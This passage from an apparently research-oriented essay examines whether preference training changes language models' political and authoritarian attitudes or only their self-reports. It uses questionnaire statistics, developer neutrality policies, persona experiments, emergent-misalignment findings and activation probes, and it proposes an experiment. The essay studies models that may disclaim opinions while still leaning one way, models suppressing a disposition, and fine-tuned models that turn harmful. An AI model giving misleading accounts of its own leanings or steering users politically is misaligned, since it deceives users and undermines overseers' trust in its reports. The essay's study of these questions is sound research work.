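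However, bad statements can't be the whole explanation in AuAu, because the closed and free-text tests used the same statements and differed only in how models answered. The correlation with the writing tasks was 0.01 for the closed test and 0.65 for the free-text test. The closed format measures something quite reliably, since its scores were more stable than the free-text scores when the team reversed the order of the options. It may largely be measuring a readiness to agree with any statement, which would have little to do with how a model writes about Saudi Arabia.

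A standard formula shows how much noise alone could do. If two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, where 1 means no random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Suppose the true correlation between closed answers and writing is 0.6. Suppose also that the closed answers have a reliability of 0.93 (their correlation between the two option orders), while the writing tasks have a reliability of only 0.5 because authoritarian texts are so rare. The observed correlation would then be about 0.41, so noise would weaken a real link considerably but not reduce it to zero. But 0.41 is well inside the interval that Einwiller's team reports, so this case is consistent with the data.

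Similarity between models weakens correlations too. Most models reject most authoritarian statements, at least in free text, which leaves little variation for a questionnaire to measure. A correlation of 0.6 across a wide range of models would fall to about 0.35 in a group whose scores vary half as much. Testing a few deliberately authoritarian models alongside the ordinary ones would raise the correlation, but it would mostly show that extreme cases can be distinguished with a questionnaire.

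A low correlation is also poor evidence of insincerity, even if the questionnaire is good. If every model understated its authoritarianism by the same amount, their relative positions would stay the same, and so would the correlation with behaviour. Understatement weakens the correlation only if some models understate more than others. By the same reasoning, the better result for free-text answers doesn't show that models are more honest when they write at length.

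A better study would match the tasks to the statements. For a statement about cracking down on protest, the model would be asked to write a protest policy, and human readers or several unrelated judges would score the result. The study would also need many more models, about 47 for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. They should come from as many developers as possible, because several versions of one model add much less information than the same number of unrelated models.

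## Does training change the attitude or only what the model says about itself?

Comparing models with one another can't show what training did to any one of them. Suppose a model accepts 40% of the statements on an authoritarianism scale before preference training and 10% afterwards. One explanation is suppression, where the model has learned not to state a disposition that still shapes the essays and policing plans it writes. The old answers should then return when something weakens the assistant character, the default speaker that post-training gives a model. Another explanation is that training changed the disposition, in which case the plans should become less authoritarian too. A third is that the model's answering habits changed, so that it refuses more often, picks the middle of the scale, or agrees less readily with statements of any kind.

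| Explanation | Self-reports | Behaviour in related tasks | When the assistant character weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Change | Stays the same | Old answers return |
| Real change | Change | Changes in the same direction | New answers mostly remain |
| Answering habits | Change, often on unrelated subjects too | Stays the same | Scores depend on whether the habit survives |

Suppression and new answering habits both leave behaviour alone, so separating them takes a closer look at the questionnaire. Let p be the share of authoritarian statements that the model accepts, and r the share of reversed statements, where accepting is the non-authoritarian answer. Then

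authoritarian lean = (p − r) / 2

readiness to agree = (p + r) / 2

If p falls from 40% to 10% and r falls from 60% to 30%, the lean stays at −10 points while the readiness to agree drops from 50% to 20%. The model rejects more statements whatever their content. If p falls by the same amount but r rises from 60% to 90%, the readiness to agree stays at 50% and the lean moves to −40 points, so the model is responding differently to the content.

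The return of old answers is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a language model has a family of response patterns that depend on its role and instructions, rather than a single underlying ideology. If they are right, training could change what the assistant says and does without changing the other characters the model can play. Weakening the assistant would then bring back the old answers even though the assistant had never been suppressing them. To show suppression, a researcher has to find the old disposition in the assistant's own work.

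A change can also be real but narrow. Einwiller and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to always oppose the death penalty. It would score lower on statements about executions, but it might be as authoritarian as before about protest.

### What developers train for

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to be even-handed on contested political questions, and both have published rules about it.

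OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. On moral questions such as euthanasia, they should give context, generally without taking a stance, but they should clearly call fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, wrong. They must not steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or by refusing to engage with controversial topics. These rules are from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update, and none of the listed changes concerns political opinions.

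OpenAI's sample answers show how declining to give an opinion can become a claim about the model. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI approves a reply that calls the topic complex and gives the arguments on each side, which leaves open whether the model has a leaning. It also approves a reply that begins "I don't have any opinions on that". This disclaimer is a self-report, and training can teach a model to produce it whether or not it is true. If a model disclaimed all opinions but argued for only one side in most of its answers, its self-report would be misleading even if nobody intended that.

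Concealment goes further than reticence because it involves trying to make people believe something false. OpenAI and Anthropic both draw this line in their rules on confidential instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the model's instructions contain a certain word, and the model should decline to answer rather than falsely say "No." Anthropic allows Claude to keep its system prompt confidential but not to claim that it has none. Although these rules aren't about political opinions, the same standard would let a model decline to share a political view but not deny a leaning it knew it had.

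A published policy of reticence therefore isn't concealment by the company, but it could still produce suppression if a leaning the model no longer states still shapes its work. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has some evidence on this. It describes an evaluation with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, in which GPT-5 grades the replies for five kinds of bias. One is "personal political expression", in which a model presents political opinions as its own. The others concern conduct, such as covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, or refusing to engage without a good reason.

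The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3, and they did better on all five measures. What the models said about themselves and how they behaved changed together, as we would expect if training had changed the attitude itself. But GPT-5 differs from the older models in much more than its political training, and a GPT-5 grader may overlook faults that GPT-5 models share. OpenAI's training also didn't stop the models from expressing personal opinions, which was still one of the three most common kinds of bias.

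A leaning that survives training may also have little effect on users. In an experiment by Aldahoul's team, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. The entire effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. When the models conversed naturally, the team detected no persuasion and could rule out even the smallest effect it had set out to detect.

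Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes character training, which rewards Claude for answers that reflect chosen traits, including treating political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The company also puts explicit instructions on neutrality in the system prompt of every Claude.ai conversation. A test on Claude.ai therefore measures the combined effect of the training and the instructions. To separate them, researchers would have to repeat the test without the system prompt.

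According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Anthropic wants Claude not to be seen as conservative or liberal. A model could achieve that just by not sharing political opinions. But Anthropic tests how a model behaves, by giving it paired requests and checking whether it treats them differently. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%.

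Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, and in its main results each developer's models are judged by one of that developer's own models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse than its average on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are old, but the difference between the two political results suggests it may be easier to train a model to look balanced than to keep it from helping with manipulation or engaging in it.

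### Asking a model where it stands

The most direct political self-report is a position on a left–right scale. Few figures are available, and the clearest come from models playing characters. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), all 791 personas placed themselves on a scale of Spanish politics from 1 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right). In one set of 441 personas, 41% answered 5, compared with 17% of the other 350 and 22% of respondents in a Spanish survey from October 2026.

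The many fives could mean that the characters are moderate or that they habitually pick a number that sounds neutral. This habit would also distort the average, because 5 is slightly left of centre on a scale from 1 to 10, where the midpoint is 5.5. A simple check is to reverse the scale, so that 1 means furthest right. A character that is slightly left of centre should then answer 6. If it answers 5 again, it is picking the number regardless of what it means.

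Even a deliberate choice of the middle is hard to interpret. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reviews research on people, who may choose a middle option because they are neutral, because they don't know enough, because the statement is unclear, or because their answer depends on the situation. A middle option makes surveys more accurate on subjects where many people are neutral, and less accurate on polarising ones. This is a problem for political self-placement, because a model trained to be balanced has an extra reason to pick the middle.

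When asked for an opinion without a scale, models may give a balanced answer instead of refusing. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro never refused a political opinion question and presented a range of reasonable views in 98% of its answers. After the researchers added a phrase assigning it a viewpoint, it took a side in most of its answers and was open about doing so in 93%. Its neutrality was easy to remove, but this isn't evidence of a hidden opinion, because the researchers chose the viewpoint. Refusal rates can depend on the language of the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which Google's Bard refused 90% of questions asked in Russian about Vladimir Putin.

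A model's description of its own politics can conflict with its answers to individual questions, as with the left-tuned Mistral that defended public education but called itself a libertarian. Such a mismatch isn't necessarily a sign of suppression. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* argues that a model's apparent politics depend on the test, so a model that calls itself a centrist could be accurately describing its concrete policy choices, even if the label doesn't fit its answers to abstract statements.

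### What happens when the assistant character goes

An informal experiment posted on an online forum came closer to testing suppression. The experimenter used reinforcement learning to stop two finished assistants, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, from identifying as AIs. Another model scored their replies to about 200 questions about identity, mostly on whether they avoided mentioning AI and partly on whether they were engaging and coherent. The experimenter didn't specify a replacement character. After training, Mistral's replies were those of a woman, often called Maria, who was usually Catholic and either an immigrant to the US or the child of immigrants. Llama's replies were those of various outdoorsy, working-class Americans, including a park ranger called Emily.

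The models answered 35 political and social questions before and after this training. A judge rated each answer from 1 (conservative) to 5 (progressive) and rated how direct it was. After training, both models' answers were more direct in every category and more progressive on most topics.

On one reading, the models leaned left all along, and the assistant's habit of neutrality hid this. Two models with quite different characters, a Catholic immigrant and a park ranger, moved in the same direction, though neither character is obviously progressive. Olmo 3 also shows that a model can lean left before any training as an assistant.

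On the other reading, the training created new characters with new opinions. The scoring model may have rated progressive characters as more engaging. The experimenter reports that, before engagement counted towards the score, the models drifted into flat denials and evasions. This is a serious problem for the hidden-leaning reading, because it suggests that removing the AI identity wasn't enough to make the models share opinions, and that the reward encouraged them to be opinionated.

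The score may have moved left without any change in opinion, because neutral answers pull it towards the middle just as random ones do. Suppose neutral answers score 3 and the answers that take a side average 4. If the share that take a side rises from 20% to 80%, the overall score goes from 3.2 to 3.8, even though the opinions the model expresses haven't changed. The experimenter could check this by comparing only the answers that take a side. Llama's variety of characters would allow a further test. If the characters' politics differ as stereotypes would suggest, the opinions probably came with the characters. A leaning that was there from the start should be much the same in all of them.

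A similar dispute arose in 2025 over models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that this training breaks the controls OpenAI had added to GPT-4o and makes it more like the text predictor it started as. The replicated model said that if it ruled the world it would make kindness mandatory, and it answered a Muslim user's question about God as though it were Muslim too.

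To test the idea, the team gave the original and retrained models prompts that people and chatbots would probably answer differently, such as a devout believer asking what the model thinks of God. GPT-4o then judged how likely each reply was to have come from a person, and it rated the retrained model's replies far higher. But people also write as villains, so the replies could sound human because retraining gave the model a new hostile character. The test can't separate the two explanations.

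Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, replied that the insecure-code models should be compared with models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason. Models trained on secure code also became less coherent, as the post acknowledges, but they did not become harmful. The original study found that models trained on insecure code requested for a legitimate reason did not become harmful either, at least in its main evaluations. The effect therefore depends on the reason for the request, which it shouldn't if writing insecure code simply removed the controls. This suggests that the model is learning something about what kind of assistant would write such code without being asked.

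The idea that a model is merely unfiltered also requires the base model to have the disposition being filtered. Olmo 3's base model rarely expressed authoritarian views in ordinary writing tasks, so removing everything that post-training added would reveal little authoritarianism.

### Looking for an attitude inside the model

In principle, researchers could bypass self-reports and look for a political attitude in a model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from them. For activations h, a simple probe computes

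score = w · h + b

where w and b come from training on labelled examples.

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang used probes to study what models know about the opinions of 22 demographic groups (*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, ICLR 2026). The information the probes found in the models' activations matched people's real answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did. Changing the internal features associated with a group made the outputs more or less like that group's answers.

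So a model can hold information about opinions that its answers don't reveal. But these are other people's opinions, which a model can predict without sharing. Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap between the model's activations and its answers to the final step, which turns activations into probabilities for words. Such a gap can therefore arise without any training to hide something, and finding one would not establish that training had suppressed an opinion.

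The "general political neurons" that Zhang's team found are closer to a stance the model itself holds. But the team identified them by comparing left-tuned and right-tuned copies, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary assistant has a leaning that it doesn't state.

A researcher could look for such a leaning by training a probe on answers in which a model openly takes a side, then applying it while the model says it has no opinion. If preference training only suppresses what the model says about its leaning, the probe should give the same reading before and after training. The main risk is that the probe detects the political slant of the question instead. Asking each question in a left-wing and a right-wing phrasing would help, because the model's own leaning should shift both readings in the same direction. The researcher would also need to shift the activations along the probe's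 direction, w, and check whether the model's policing plans change, since a probe can find information that the model never uses.

### Olmo 3 and the three explanations

Einwiller's team designed its tests partly because it thought questionnaires might reveal attitudes that safety training hides in ordinary use. Olmo 3's results fit that idea poorly. If training suppressed self-reports, the rate of authoritarian answers should have fallen after supervised fine-tuning, but the closed-format rate rose. Safeguards also don't seem to explain the low rate in Olmo 3's writing tasks, because the base version had no safeguards and its rate was low too.

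A real change in attitude doesn't fit the results well either, because Olmo's writing did not become more authoritarian. The best explanation for the answers to closed questions is a change in answering habits, with fewer random choices and perhaps more indiscriminate agreement. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that their results don't indicate a strong effect of instruction tuning on authoritarianism, which seems right.

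The finished Olmo's closed answers on authoritarian aggression were much harsher than its prose. Suppression could explain that gap, but a habit of agreeing would explain it just as well. Persona experiments by Debevc and colleagues suggest a way to check how far a model's answers reflect what the statements mean. The researchers counted how often a model's most common answer moved it towards its assigned political position. The share ranged from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 89%, depending on the model and the position. If a model can't answer as a socialist when asked, its default score is probably very weak evidence of its attitudes.

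### An experiment that would decide

The Olmo 3 checkpoints can't settle the question, because each training stage changes the self-reports, the writing and the answering habits at once. A better experiment would start from the version of Olmo 3 that has had only supervised fine-tuning and give copies of it different preference training:

- Reports: the preferred answer rejects an authoritarian statement or accepts a reversed one, in equal numbers, so the model can't succeed by always agreeing or disagreeing.
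- Conduct: the preferred answer is a policing plan, protest law or speech that protects people's rights, and no example asks for the model's opinion.
- Control: both answers cover the same political subjects and take the same position, but one is clearer.

The researchers would repeat each kind of training several times, since runs can differ by chance. They would then give every copy new statements, both plain and reversed, and tasks on the same topics. For a statement about banning demonstrations, for example, the task would be to draft rules for demonstrations. People who don't know which copy wrote a text would judge how authoritarian it is.

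The main result would be how much of the change in reports carries over to conduct:

transfer = extra change in conduct / extra change in reports

where "extra" means beyond the change in the control copies. Suppose the reports training lowers the authoritarian lean by 28 points more than the control training does. If the share of authoritarian plans falls by only 2 points more, the transfer is 0.07, and the training has mostly changed what the model says about itself. If the share falls by 21 points more, the transfer is 0.75, and the disposition has probably changed too. The copies trained on conduct would show whether the plans could have changed that much, and whether a model's self-reports follow when only its conduct has been trained.

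Low transfer would not show whether the model still had its old disposition despite the new answers. To test this, the researchers would then weaken the assistant character in every copy, for instance by briefly training each copy on non-political conversations between people. If the old answers return in the reports copies while the control copies stay where they were, and the plans had kept their old slant throughout, suppression would be by far the best explanation. If the new answers persist but the plans never changed, the model has learned a lasting way of answering questionnaires that has little to do with its other work.

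The tasks need to give a model real opportunities to be authoritarian. If about 20% of the texts are authoritarian to begin with, around 900 texts from each version would usually be enough to detect a fall to 15%. With tasks like AuAu's, where the finished Olmo's rate was below 2%, detecting a fall from 1.5% to 1.2% would take about 23,000 texts from each version.
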